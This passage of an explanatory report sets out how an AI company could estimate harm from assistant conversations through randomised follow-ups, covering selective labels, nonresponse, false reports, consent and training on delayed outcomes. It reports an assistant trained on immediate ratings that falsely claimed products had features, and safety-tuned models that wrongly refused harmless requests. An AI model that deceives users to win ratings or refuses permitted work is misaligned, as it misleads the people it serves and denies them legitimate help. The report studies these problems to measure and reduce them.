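A change in use can still introduce bias if it disrupts the sampling. Suppose the company gives every flagged conversation a 5.8% chance of a follow-up, and a rush of tax questions doubles the number of flagged conversations to 40,000. The draw would select about 2,300 of them, more than the whole budget allows. If staff coped by skipping the calls that looked long or awkward, nobody would know the real inclusion probabilities. The company should instead choose at random which of the selected conversations to drop, and adjust the weights to match.

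The company can label some new transcripts every month and retrain the classifier to keep it accurate. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with 32 labelled examples, 16 of them high-stakes, from the kind of text they were testing. With more examples, it beat their best prompted language model. If 2% of traffic is high-stakes, someone would have to read about 800 random transcripts to find 16 high-stakes ones. It would be quicker to take all 16 from flagged conversations, but then the classifier would get no examples of the high-stakes conversations it misses.

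### Learning only from the cases it picked

In this problem, which researchers call *selective labels*, earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. A model that predicts who will return can therefore learn only from defendants who were free before trial. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes, medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test, the results can give a false idea of how accurate an earlier test was.

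An AI company that followed up only flagged conversations would have this problem. Its records would include only harms that followed flagged conversations, so the classifier would appear to catch 100% of harms. With the probe's error rates and the harm rates above, it would actually catch about 22%.

Retraining on those records could make the classifier worse. Suppose it gives questions about filing deadlines low scores, so the company never follows up on them. The new training data would then contain no harm after such questions, and nothing in it would lead the next version to score them higher. If the company treated the missing outcomes as evidence of safety, the next version would score these questions even lower.

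*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the effect of selective labels in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Models trained only on the outcomes of investigated calls did worse than models trained on the outcomes of all calls.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard statistical corrections for selectively checked data often fail, even if the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions about what to check. One reason is that reweighting the checked cases can't make up for cases that had no chance of being checked.

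*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for getting a single estimate rather than a range. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether someone checks a case must be unrelated to its outcome. Second, no kind of case can have a near-zero chance of being checked. Court records may well violate the first condition, because a judge can see things in the courtroom that aren't in the file.

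An AI company is in a better position because it can choose cases by lottery and set the chances itself. It should train the classifier on conversations picked by the lottery, weighted by their inclusion probabilities. If staff want to call someone because a transcript worries them, they should, but they should leave the result out of the estimate unless the lottery also picked that conversation.

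If a lottery chooses which interactions to follow up, and every interaction has at least a minimum chance of being chosen, then having labels only for the chosen ones doesn't bias the monthly estimate of harm. Serious harms are still too rare for a classifier to learn quickly from outcomes, but stakes are easier to label because someone can do it by reading the transcript.

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

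Some harms develop over several conversations. The bookkeeper might ask about poor sleep one week and a rude manager the next, then ask how long her savings would last, and finally how to word a letter. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time could give all four a low score.

The surrounding text can change what a message means. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same chat message may be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child, so the researchers grouped messages into blocks of 50 lines before labelling them. Sharma and colleagues' rubric likewise gives a higher rating when the assistant validates a user's views repeatedly than when it does so once in 20 or more messages.

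Even a whole conversation may contain too little context. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot. One user had explained to Ash a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, Ash's safety classifier didn't react.

A company could score all of a user's conversations from the past month together. This would be more intrusive than scoring each one separately, because the company would be building a picture of the user's life from conversations that reveal little on their own. Users might reasonably expect the company to ask their permission first.

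Even if the company scores conversations together, it still has to decide how to count the harm. Suppose the bookkeeper had ten conversations about her job before she resigned and lost her home. If the company counts each one as followed by a serious harm, her single loss adds ten harms to the estimated total on average, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. The company could instead count a tenth of a harm for each conversation, or it could sample users and ask each of them about the whole month.

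### Unequal attention to different groups

A classifier can also direct follow-ups towards some groups of people and away from others, even if it has no data on who belongs to which group. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits, so the researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods. They found that Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

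Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know who had underpaid among people the agency hadn't targeted, so they used nearly 72,000 random audits, which avoid the problem of selective labels. They then simulated several rules for choosing which claimants to audit, each with the same total number of audits.

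| Who gets audited | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to total underpayment. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim are more common on Black claimants' returns and lead to large overclaims. The largest total underpayments mostly come from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Prediction errors also add to the gap, as the rows for predicted and true overclaims show. One possible reason is that the birth records the agency uses are more often missing the father's name when a Black taxpayer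 claims the child.

The existing target is also cheaper to pursue. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting total underpayment would make these audits nearly ten times as expensive overall, but that the extra underpayment found would exceed the extra cost.

If an AI company measures stakes in money, it will mostly call wealthier users, because they have more to lose. Sharma and colleagues' rubric avoids this by treating a financial decision as high-stakes if it involves more than $10,000 or more than 20% of a person's assets. A company that trains its classifier on complaints would favour people who complain. One that prefers outcomes it can confirm with a short survey may neglect those that take an hour to explain.

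Unlike a tax audit, a follow-up may help the person who receives it, so too few calls can be as unfair as too many. Suppose 50,000 of the month's conversations are in Portuguese and 1,000 of those are truly high-stakes, but the classifier flags only 200. Under the severity split, the company would find about 8 serious harms to these users in a year, compared with about 36 if the classifier had flagged all 1,000. The weighted estimate for Portuguese speakers would still be unbiased but very imprecise, and the company would have fewer examples from which to learn what went wrong.

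The company can detect such gaps by reading random transcripts in each language and comparing how many high-stakes conversations the classifier misses. It can also set a minimum number of follow-ups for each language. Gaps by race or income are harder to detect because the company usually doesn't know these facts about its users, and guessing them from names would create a privacy problem.

### A classifier that depends on the assistant

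A probe reads the activations of one model. When the company replaces that model, it generally has to train a new probe, and a score of 0.8 may no longer mean what it used to. The company should run the old and new probes on the same conversations before comparing scores from different months.

The probe's scores may also reflect the assistant's misunderstandings. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that jokes lower the scores of some serious requests because the monitored model misinterprets the user's intent. If so, the probe may give low scores to the conversations in which the assistant is most likely to answer badly. A separate classifier that reads only the text and uses a different model is less likely to make the same mistakes.

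### Checking unflagged conversations at random

A random check of unflagged conversations can use either transcripts or follow-ups. Reading transcripts shows how many high-stakes conversations the classifier misses, and nobody has to contact the users. In the example with the probe, 11,400 of the 981,600 unflagged conversations (1.2%) are high-stakes, so experts who read 1,000 random unflagged conversations would find about 12 high-stakes ones. The company could then estimate that the probe catches between 32% and 64% of high-stakes conversations. This range is wide, but it would show that the probe misses a large share of them.

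Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, checked Ash's safety classifier this way. They drew 20,000 sessions at random and had a language model look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 sessions, of which the safety classifier had detected 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier had missed 15% of the real cases among the 800. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had still given the user details of a crisis service.

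The language model might have missed cases too, so clinicians also read 600 random sessions without seeing its verdicts. They found six cases, all of which the language model had flagged. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 54% to 100%. The chatbot had provided crisis details in all six, so the failure rate is below 0.5% of sessions, with 95% confidence. That limit still allows for up to 100 failures in the 20,000 sessions, although the researchers found only three.

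The company also needs random follow-ups on unflagged conversations to learn about outcomes. The chance that these detect a problem depends on how common it is. The table shows the chance that the 831 ordinary follow-ups in the severity split include at least one case.

| Share of ordinary conversations affected | Conversations affected each month | Chance of finding a case in one month | Chance of finding a case in a year |
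|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 56% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 8% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 9% |

The company would therefore quickly notice if a faulty update started to harm one ordinary user in a hundred. A problem that affects one in 10,000 would probably take months to notice, even though it would harm about 1,200 people a year. To have a 95% chance of finding it within a month, the company would need about 30,000 ordinary follow-ups.

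A single case is also too little to estimate precisely how common a problem is. If one of the 831 users has lost a residence permit, the 95% confidence interval for the number of similar losses that month runs from about 30 to 6,600. The company can learn more by searching its other transcripts for questions about filing deadlines, checking the answers against the official dates, and following up on the answers that were wrong.

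Random selection doesn't help if the check misses the harm. Elzayn and colleagues note that even the tax agency's intensive random audits miss some underpayment, mostly among people with the highest incomes. Similarly, a user who still believes a false date may tell the interviewer that everything went well.

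## What if people do not answer, or answer wrongly?

A company can draw its sample perfectly and still get a biased estimate, because it can't control who replies. Suppose it calls 1,000 users from flagged conversations, and 50 of them (5%) were seriously harmed. If 30% of the harmed users and 60% of the others reply, the company hears from 15 harmed users and 570 unharmed ones. Among those who reply, the harm rate is 15 in 585, or 2.6%, about half the true rate.

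This error is called nonresponse bias. Carlson's *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World* gives it as the difference between the average outcomes of people who respond and people who don't, multiplied by the share who don't. In the example, 35 of the 415 silent users (8.4%) came to harm, compared with 2.6% of those who responded, so the bias is (2.6% − 8.4%) × 41.5%, or −2.4 percentage points. If the silent users fared the same as the others, there is no bias even when few people respond. A fairly high response rate can still mislead if they fared much worse.

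### When reweighting the replies works

The company can treat replying as a second lottery and divide each reply's weight by the estimated chance of getting it. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged users use the assistant often. Of these frequent users, 80% reply and 2% were harmed. Of the occasional users, 40% reply and 8% were harmed. The company hears from 8 harmed users in the first group and 16 in the second, so the raw rate is 24 in 600, or 4%. Dividing by the response rates gives 8/0.8 + 16/0.4 = 50 harmed users out of 1,000, which is the correct rate of 5%.

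This works if answers are *missing at random*, meaning that among users the company weights alike, whether someone replies does not depend on the outcome. It fails when answers are missing because of the outcome. In the first example, the company can't tell harmed users from others, so it gives all 585 replies the same weight and the estimate stays at 2.6%. The company can't detect the error from the replies, because they would look the same if only 2.6% of the silent users had been harmed.

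Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, simulated both cases for Statistics Canada. Their response weights could use only basic facts about each dwelling, such as its location. When an unrecorded trait such as busyness affected both the outcome and the chance of a reply, the weights could not remove all the bias. An AI company knows much more about users who do not reply, because it has their transcripts. But the bookkeeper may not reply because she lost her home and her phone contract after the conversation, which the transcript would not show.

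### Pursuing a random share of the silent users

*The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004, a reprinted excerpt from their 1946 article) proposes the classic remedy. Researchers first send everyone a cheap questionnaire. They then send interviewers to a random share of the people who don't return it, and give the answers from those interviews extra weight.

In the example, the company might pick one in five of the 415 silent users and try much harder to reach these 83, with calls at different times of day, a larger payment and a shorter form. If all of them answer, 7 will report serious harm on average. Each of the 83 represents five silent users, so the estimate is 15 + 7 × 5 = 50 harms, or 5%. Adding the new answers to the old ones without this weighting would give 22 harms among 668 users, or 3.3%, which is too low.

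Some of the 83 won't answer. If 65 do, including 4 of the 7 harmed users, the estimate is about 4.1%, which is still too low but much closer than 2.6%.

The company has to pick these users at random. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, warn that analysts who can pursue anyone may go for "quick wins", people they expect to resemble those who have already replied. They add that, at least if everyone in the subsample responds, an unbiased estimate would leave out late replies from people outside it, because the subsample already represents them. But survey managers hate to throw answers away, so the US Census Bureau counts these late replies as early ones and accepts a small bias. It limits this bias by drawing the subsample late, when few such replies are still to come.

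### Fewer people, more effort on each

Pursuing people who don't reply is expensive, so the company has to approach fewer people. Suppose an interview costs £9 if the user replies to the first request and £45 if the company has to pursue them. The table shows what £18,000 would buy if the company spent it all on flagged users and everyone it pursued eventually answered.

| | First replies only | Half of the silent users pursued |
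|---|---|---|
| Users approached | 3,419 | 1,233 |
| Interviews after the first request | 2,000 | 721 |
| Interviews after pursuit | 0 | 256 |
| Average estimate of the harm rate | 2.6% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.35 points | 0.80 points |
| Typical total error | 2.5 points | 0.80 points |

The second plan yields half as many interviews, but its total error is only a third as large.

Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out the best share of silent people to pursue. If only completed interviews cost money, the share is the square root of the ratio of the cheap interview's cost to the expensive one's, here √(9/45), or 45%. Carlson shows that the formula still holds if some of the people pursued never respond. But the formula assumes that outcomes vary as much among silent people as among those who answered. If harm is more common among silent users, the company should pursue somewhat more of them.

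The 2004 General Social Survey, a large American survey, used this design. After about ten weeks, 2,171 people had not taken part but still might. The interviewers dropped half of them at random and spent about ten more weeks on the rest. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, reports a weighted response rate of 70.4%, similar to earlier rounds. The people who took part late were more likely to have a degree, a full-time job and a high household income, so leaving them out would have made the survey under-represent people with these characteristics.

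Correcting for nonresponse can also make an estimate worse. In *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009), about 53,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania answered a postal survey (response rates of 27% and 39%). The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, and 91% answered. In California, men made up 10.6% of this second group but 6.0% of the first, and combining the samples cut the total error for that figure by about 70%. But the two groups rated their hospitals identically. For those ratings, the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the first sample alone, because a few hundred nurses now represented tens of thousands. The researchers could not have known that the ratings matched without the second survey.

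### Tracing patients who stopped coming to the clinic

A study of HIV clinics in Zambia shows how much difference missing answers can make. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 people on treatment at 64 clinics. About 17% of them, or 28,111, were more than 90 days late for an appointment, and the clinics usually didn't know why. The researchers randomly chose 2,892 of these lost patients from 32 of the clinics. Health workers searched paper records, telephoned, and went looking for people by bicycle, bus and motorcycle, making at least three attempts to find each person.

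They found out whether 2,163 of the 2,892 patients were alive, and 17% had died. The clinics' records had put deaths within two years at 1.9% of all patients. Weighting the traced patients to represent all the lost ones raised that figure to 7.0% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 8.4%).

The missing deaths also distorted comparisons. The corrected death rate was eight times the recorded rate in Lusaka Province and three times the recorded rate in Eastern Province. Eastern Province had the highest death rate in the clinics' records, but Western Province had the highest after correction. An AI company could make the same mistake when it compares topics or versions of its assistant, if harmed users are less likely to answer in some groups than in others.

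A programme in Kenya shows how leaving out the weights can understate deaths. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) reports that 3,624 of 8,977 patients had missed visits, and that outreach workers found 621 of them. The recorded death rate within a year was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that the workers discovered raised it to only 2.8%, but weighting the 621 to represent all 3,624 raised it to between 9.2% and 9.9%. These weighted figures are less secure than Zambia's, because the workers gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment instead of choosing by plain lottery.

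Tracing people who don't answer can be inexpensive. Rosen and Ketlhapile (2010), in *Cost of using a patient tracer to reduce loss to follow-up*, describe a social worker in Johannesburg who tried to trace 493 lost patients by telephone, at an average cost of $18 each. She learned what had happened to 260 of them. Many had never left care, since 79 had moved to another clinic and 29 said they hadn't missed an appointment. An AI company will also have silent users who have only changed their email address.

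### How bad could the missing answers be?

The health workers in Zambia never found a quarter of the patients they looked for. Those patients' records resembled the records of the patients they did find, but this is only weak evidence that the two groups fared alike. In Johannesburg, the social worker traced 63% of patients whose last blood test showed a fairly healthy immune system, but only 49% of the others.

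Worst-case bounds avoid any assumption about the people nobody reached. The lower bound counts them all as unharmed and the upper bound counts them all as harmed. In Zambia, about 368 of the 2,892 patients were known to be dead and 729 remained unaccounted for. The share of these lost patients who had died was therefore somewhere between 13% and 38%. For the company's 1,000 flagged users, the first replies alone give bounds of 1.5% and 43%. After the company pursues 83 silent users and 65 of them answer, the bounds narrow to 3.5% and 12.5%. (These figures leave out the luck of the draw, which widens the range further.)

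The upper bound is nearly useless for ordinary conversations. If 1% of the users in them never answered, the worst case, in which all of those users were harmed, would add 9,800 harms to a true total of 1,980.

The company can get a narrower range by assuming how much more often silent users came to harm than those who replied. If both groups came to harm equally often, the rate for flagged users would be 2.6%. It would be 3.6% if silent users came to harm twice as often, and 6.8% if they came to harm five times as often. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* applies this method to five African HIV programmes, with assumptions based on earlier tracing studies. Estimated deaths rose by 27% to 73% across the programmes.

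Such assumptions need evidence, because people who don't answer haven't always fared badly. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* describes a programme in Botswana where nearly 60% of the patients who seemed lost had died. But *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* reports that in South Africa's Western Cape, lost patients whom researchers found through linked health records had died less often than patients who stayed in care. Following up even a small sample of its own silent users would give the company a better idea of how they fared than a guess based on other groups.

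### When the answers are wrong

Some users who do answer will get things wrong. After six weeks, the bookkeeper may not remember whether she had decided to resign before or after she asked the assistant. She may also tell the story in a way that makes her look sensible. *Research participation effects* lists self-deception and the wish to make a good impression among the known causes of error in surveys. Questions about facts and dates, such as her last day at work, leave less room for these errors than questions about whether the advice was good.

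Other people's accounts can be wrong too. The health workers in Zambia sometimes had to ask relatives or neighbours. According to *Retention and viral suppression in a cohort of HIV patients*, when the accounts differed, the researchers believed whoever was closer to the patient, such as a spouse over a neighbour. They also counted a patient as alive if someone who knew the patient hadn't heard of their death, which probably missed some deaths. An AI company should hardly ever contact relatives, since this would reveal that the user had asked for advice.

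A user who remembers everything that happened can still be wrong about what caused it. Someone who lost a job in a round of redundancies may blame the assistant's advice on dealing with the boss, and someone who found a good job may credit the assistant with a choice they had already made. In the AI Security Institute's trial, most people who had only chatted about hobbies still said they had followed the assistant's advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues caution that a later event on the same topic doesn't show that the conversation caused it. An interviewer should first ask what happened, then what part the assistant played, and the company should record the second answer as an opinion.

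### Correcting for false reports

Suppose 90% of users who were seriously harmed report it, and 0.2% of the others wrongly report serious harm. Of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, 1,980 ended in serious harm. Following up on all 1,000,000 would produce 1,782 true reports, plus 1,996 false ones from the other 998,020 conversations. The measured rate would be 0.38%, almost twice the true rate of 0.198%, even though nearly everyone answered correctly.

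In general, if θ is the true rate, *r* the share of real harms that users report and *f* the share of unharmed users who report one,

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

In the example, this is (0.3778% − 0.2%)/(0.9 − 0.002), which is 0.198%, as it should be.

The correction works only if the company knows *f* very accurately. If it assumed that *f* was 0.1%, it would estimate about 3,090 harms, and if it assumed 0.3%, about 870. To measure *f* with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, it would have to question about 8,000 people it knew were unharmed. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, false reports would add noise to the estimate. With 2,000 random follow-ups, they would raise the standard error of the total from about 990 harms to 1,530.

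Pinterest has the same difficulty with the language model that labels its images. Dobi and colleagues advise using the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and at Pinterest it is more than half. They estimate the error rates from a random part of the same daily sample, because the labeller may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others, and a hand-picked test set could contain a different mix. When the measured rate suddenly rises, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the violations that influence the estimate most.

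Checking individual reports would suit the invented company better than a formula. With its budget split between 247 flagged and 1,753 ordinary follow-ups, it would receive about 17 reports of serious harm a month. Only about 4% of the reports from flagged users would be false, compared with 69% of those from ordinary users, whose reports also carry far more weight in the estimate. An interviewer could ring everyone who reported serious harm again or, with their permission, look at a letter from the immigration office or the landlord. If these checks removed every false report, the company would only need to divide its estimate by 0.9 to allow for the harms that users don't report. To find out whether 0.9 is right, it would also need to check some of the users who said everything was fine.

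False reports and nonresponse tend to push the estimate in opposite directions. A plausible total could therefore result from two large errors that cancel out, in which case correcting only one would make the estimate worse.

### Does the call change what happens next?

A call can affect what the user does later. The bookkeeper may realise during the interview that she can't pay next month's rent, and ask for help sooner. That is good for her, but if the company calls her again after six months, she no longer represents users who were never called.

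Beres, Mody and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of tracer contact on return to care*, tested for such an effect using the Zambian lottery. The researchers had randomly selected 4,380 of 24,164 lost patients for tracing, and health workers reached 1,158 of them in time to be counted. Within two years, 26.7% of the selected patients had returned to care, compared with 25.1% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that contact raised the chance of return by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 8, so contact may have had no effect.

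Among patients who had actually left care, however, returns were more than twice as frequent in the first week after contact as two to four weeks after it, so contact may have prompted some people to return sooner. Contact typically came 15 months after the clinic had lost track of the patient, and earlier contact might have a larger effect.

The company can run the same test at no extra cost, because it also picks users by lottery. Within each stratum, it should compare everyone it selected with everyone it didn't, on an outcome it can observe for both, such as whether they keep using the assistant. Comparing only the users who answered would be misleading because, as Beres and colleagues point out, whatever makes a patient easy to reach probably also makes it easier for that patient to return. For outcomes after six months, the company could avoid the effect of earlier calls by drawing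 a fresh sample of users it hasn't called before.

### Consent and privacy

Concern about privacy is a likely reason that people with the most at stake don't answer. In Johannesburg, 140 of the 493 lost patients had given the clinic no contact details. Among the 70 who admitted stopping treatment, 9 said the reason was fear of disclosure or other family problems. A user who asked an assistant how to leave a violent partner may share a phone or an email account with that partner. Even a message that says "We'd like to ask about your recent conversation" could put the user in danger, so the first contact shouldn't reveal the topic or, ideally, that there was a conversation.

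The company should ask users for permission to follow up well before it needs to, because many will probably refuse if it first asks after a crisis. It could ask all users when they sign up and let them change their minds at any time. Users who refuse can't be selected, so the company should either say that its estimate covers only users who agreed or include the rest in the worst-case bounds.

The company also has to stop pursuing people who refuse. Hansen and Hurwitz's method treats refusals and unanswered calls alike, and survey organisations often send their most persuasive interviewers to people who have said no. Pressing people in this way is harder to justify when the subject is their divorce or debts. If 10% of flagged users refuse and the company respects this, the gap between its lower and upper bounds will be at least 10 percentage points, however much it spends on following up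 the others.

The company can still make answering less risky for users. Its estimate requires each reply's stratum and weight, but not the sender's identity, so it could offer users who won't talk to an interviewer a short anonymous form for reporting whether anything went seriously wrong. But it couldn't check these reports or help the people who sent them, and in a small stratum it might still be able to guess who they were.

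## Can the same follow-ups be used to train the model?

A company can train its assistant on follow-ups, but it then needs new ones to evaluate the trained version. Developers now train largely on immediate approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly. With follow-ups, the reward model could also learn from what the bookkeeper thinks of the advice six weeks later and whether she has found work.

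When she pressed the thumbs-up button, she was partly predicting how her resignation would go, and the assistant had just influenced that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its immediate ratings by giving better advice or by making users too hopeful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on the user's next message, such as a complaint that the assistant ignored an instruction. These messages are from real users and require no follow-up calls, but like immediate ratings, they come before the users have acted on the answer.

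Quick measures can mislead even when nobody is trying to please anyone. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes simulated businesses that restock their products. Optimizing a daily score for each product raised the scores but lowered profit over 90 days, because the scores didn't reflect how delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash linked one day's orders to the next.

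### Simulating the outcome instead of waiting

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating what happens after the conversation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this in an online shop:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about three options. Only the assistant can see which features each option has.
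2. The customer buys one of the options or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, so the customer learns whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The customer then compares the service with that of a second shop.
5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons.

They also trained assistants on comparisons made before step 3, as in ordinary RLHF, and repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and online courses. They measured how well customers really did with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows results for a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

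| When the simulated customer judged the service | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate judgements got almost perfect ratings, partly by claiming that products had features they lacked. Hindsight helped even when a small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a user's, because the assistant can't mislead a simulator whose prompt leaves out the conversation.

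They then tested two versions of another small model on 200 people, who each played a customer in one of ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings would have shown no real difference between the two assistants. If we treat participants as independent, the gap in later ratings is much too large to be due to chance. But participants saw prepared replies in only ten scenarios, so the size of the gap in other conversations is less certain.

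### What simulation leaves untested

In these experiments, the outcome came from a table of product features, and participants learned it within minutes. No such table exists for the outcome of resigning from a job. If a simulator overestimated how quickly people find new jobs, training would favour advice to resign, even though the assistant had no influence on the simulator.

Real outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose 70% of users do well after good career advice and 60% after bad advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need about 350 follow-ups on each kind of advice. A simulated shop can produce thousands of clear results overnight, but 2,000 follow-ups a month, spread over every subject, is not many for training. They may be more useful for checking a simulator. The company could simulate what happened after conversations it has already followed up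 on, then compare the simulated outcomes with what users reported.

Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration and gave higher ratings. The best one scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer models may do better, but in this study more capable models weren't reliably more realistic users. Liang and colleagues did check their simulated customer against people, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out disagreement in about a quarter of cases.

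Even in hindsight, people may not learn that another option would have been better, and this also limits real follow-ups. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that it had the racks and had no reason to complain. Similarly, the bookkeeper can report how resigning turned out, but not how staying would have.

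Users whose beliefs an assistant has distorted may remain satisfied too, so a company that trained on later satisfaction alone could reward the distortion.

### When high-stakes conversations dominate the training data

Under the severity split, flagged conversations make up 1,169 of the company's 2,000 follow-ups, or 58%, but only 2% of traffic. Suppose a change to the assistant, such as adding a warning to every answer, raises later ratings by 0.2 points in flagged conversations and lowers them by 0.1 in ordinary ones. The average rating in the sample would rise by about 0.08 points, so training would favour the change, even though the average across all the month's conversations would fall by about 0.09.

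Safety training provides some evidence of this problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained only on difficult harmful requests refused 32–36% of plain harmless ones. Mixing in an equal number of harmless requests that resembled attacks cut the refusal rate to 14–17%. But the success rate of attacks rose somewhat, from 2.1% to 5.1% on one test.

The developers of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model had a similar experience, according to *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026). They added examples of refusals without adding general conversations, whose share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Wrongful refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of them, but the model still refused some users who wanted to help a friend in crisis, until the developers added more examples of good answers about crises. So the company needs successful high-stakes conversations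 in its training data as well as failures. (These experiments trained models to refuse, whereas follow-ups would reward any answer that turned out well, so the effect might be milder.)

### Restoring the right mix with weights

The company can correct the mix by giving each example a weight equal to its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. Let V₁ be the average training error, or loss, on flagged conversations and V₂ the average on ordinary ones. The weights are 0.02/0.58 = 0.034 and 0.98/0.42 = 2.36, so the weighted loss is

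0.58 × 0.034 × V₁ + 0.42 × 2.36 × V₂ = 0.02V₁ + 0.98V₂

which is the loss over the whole month's traffic. This is inverse-probability weighting again, on a scale where the average weight is 1.

In *CRISP*, Mohanty, Rustandi and Sheibani (2026) found that weights helped when they trained fraud detectors on a reduced dataset. They had removed 95% of the non-fraudulent records, keeping a larger share of the suspicious-looking ones. With weights capped at 20, the detector kept 99.2% of the performance it had with all the data, compared with 97.4% without weights. These figures come from very few runs, and the detectors were decision trees rather than neural networks.

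Large weights can make training unstable, because a neural network learns in small steps from a few examples at a time. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has one adjustable number. The best value is 1, but training can also settle at −1, which is worse. Examples that move the number towards 1 make up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 6.

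Without the weight, each of these examples would halve the number's distance from 1. The weight makes the step six times as long, so the number passes 1 and lands twice as far from it on the other side. Starting from 1.1, it would move to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, and the other examples would then bring it to −1. Shorter steps would prevent this here, but they slow training.

The invented company's largest weight, 2.36, should cause little trouble. But if the company sampled strictly by score, it would need a minimum sampling probability to prevent extreme weights.

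Another remedy is to draw examples in the right proportions for each training step instead of weighting them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that this has the same effect on average as weighting but with less random variation. When they trained translation models, the variance of one measure of step size was 0.62 with this method and 2.25 with weights. But models that saw the same scarce examples repeatedly began to overfit, learning those examples' peculiarities.

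A training set of 2,000 follow-ups in the true proportions would contain only 40 flagged ones, and each ordinary one would appear more than twice. It would therefore leave out most of the serious harms the company had paid to find. Li and colleagues had good results when they oversampled scarce languages at first and finished training in the true proportions. A company could try the same with follow-ups.

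### Do weights still work in large networks?

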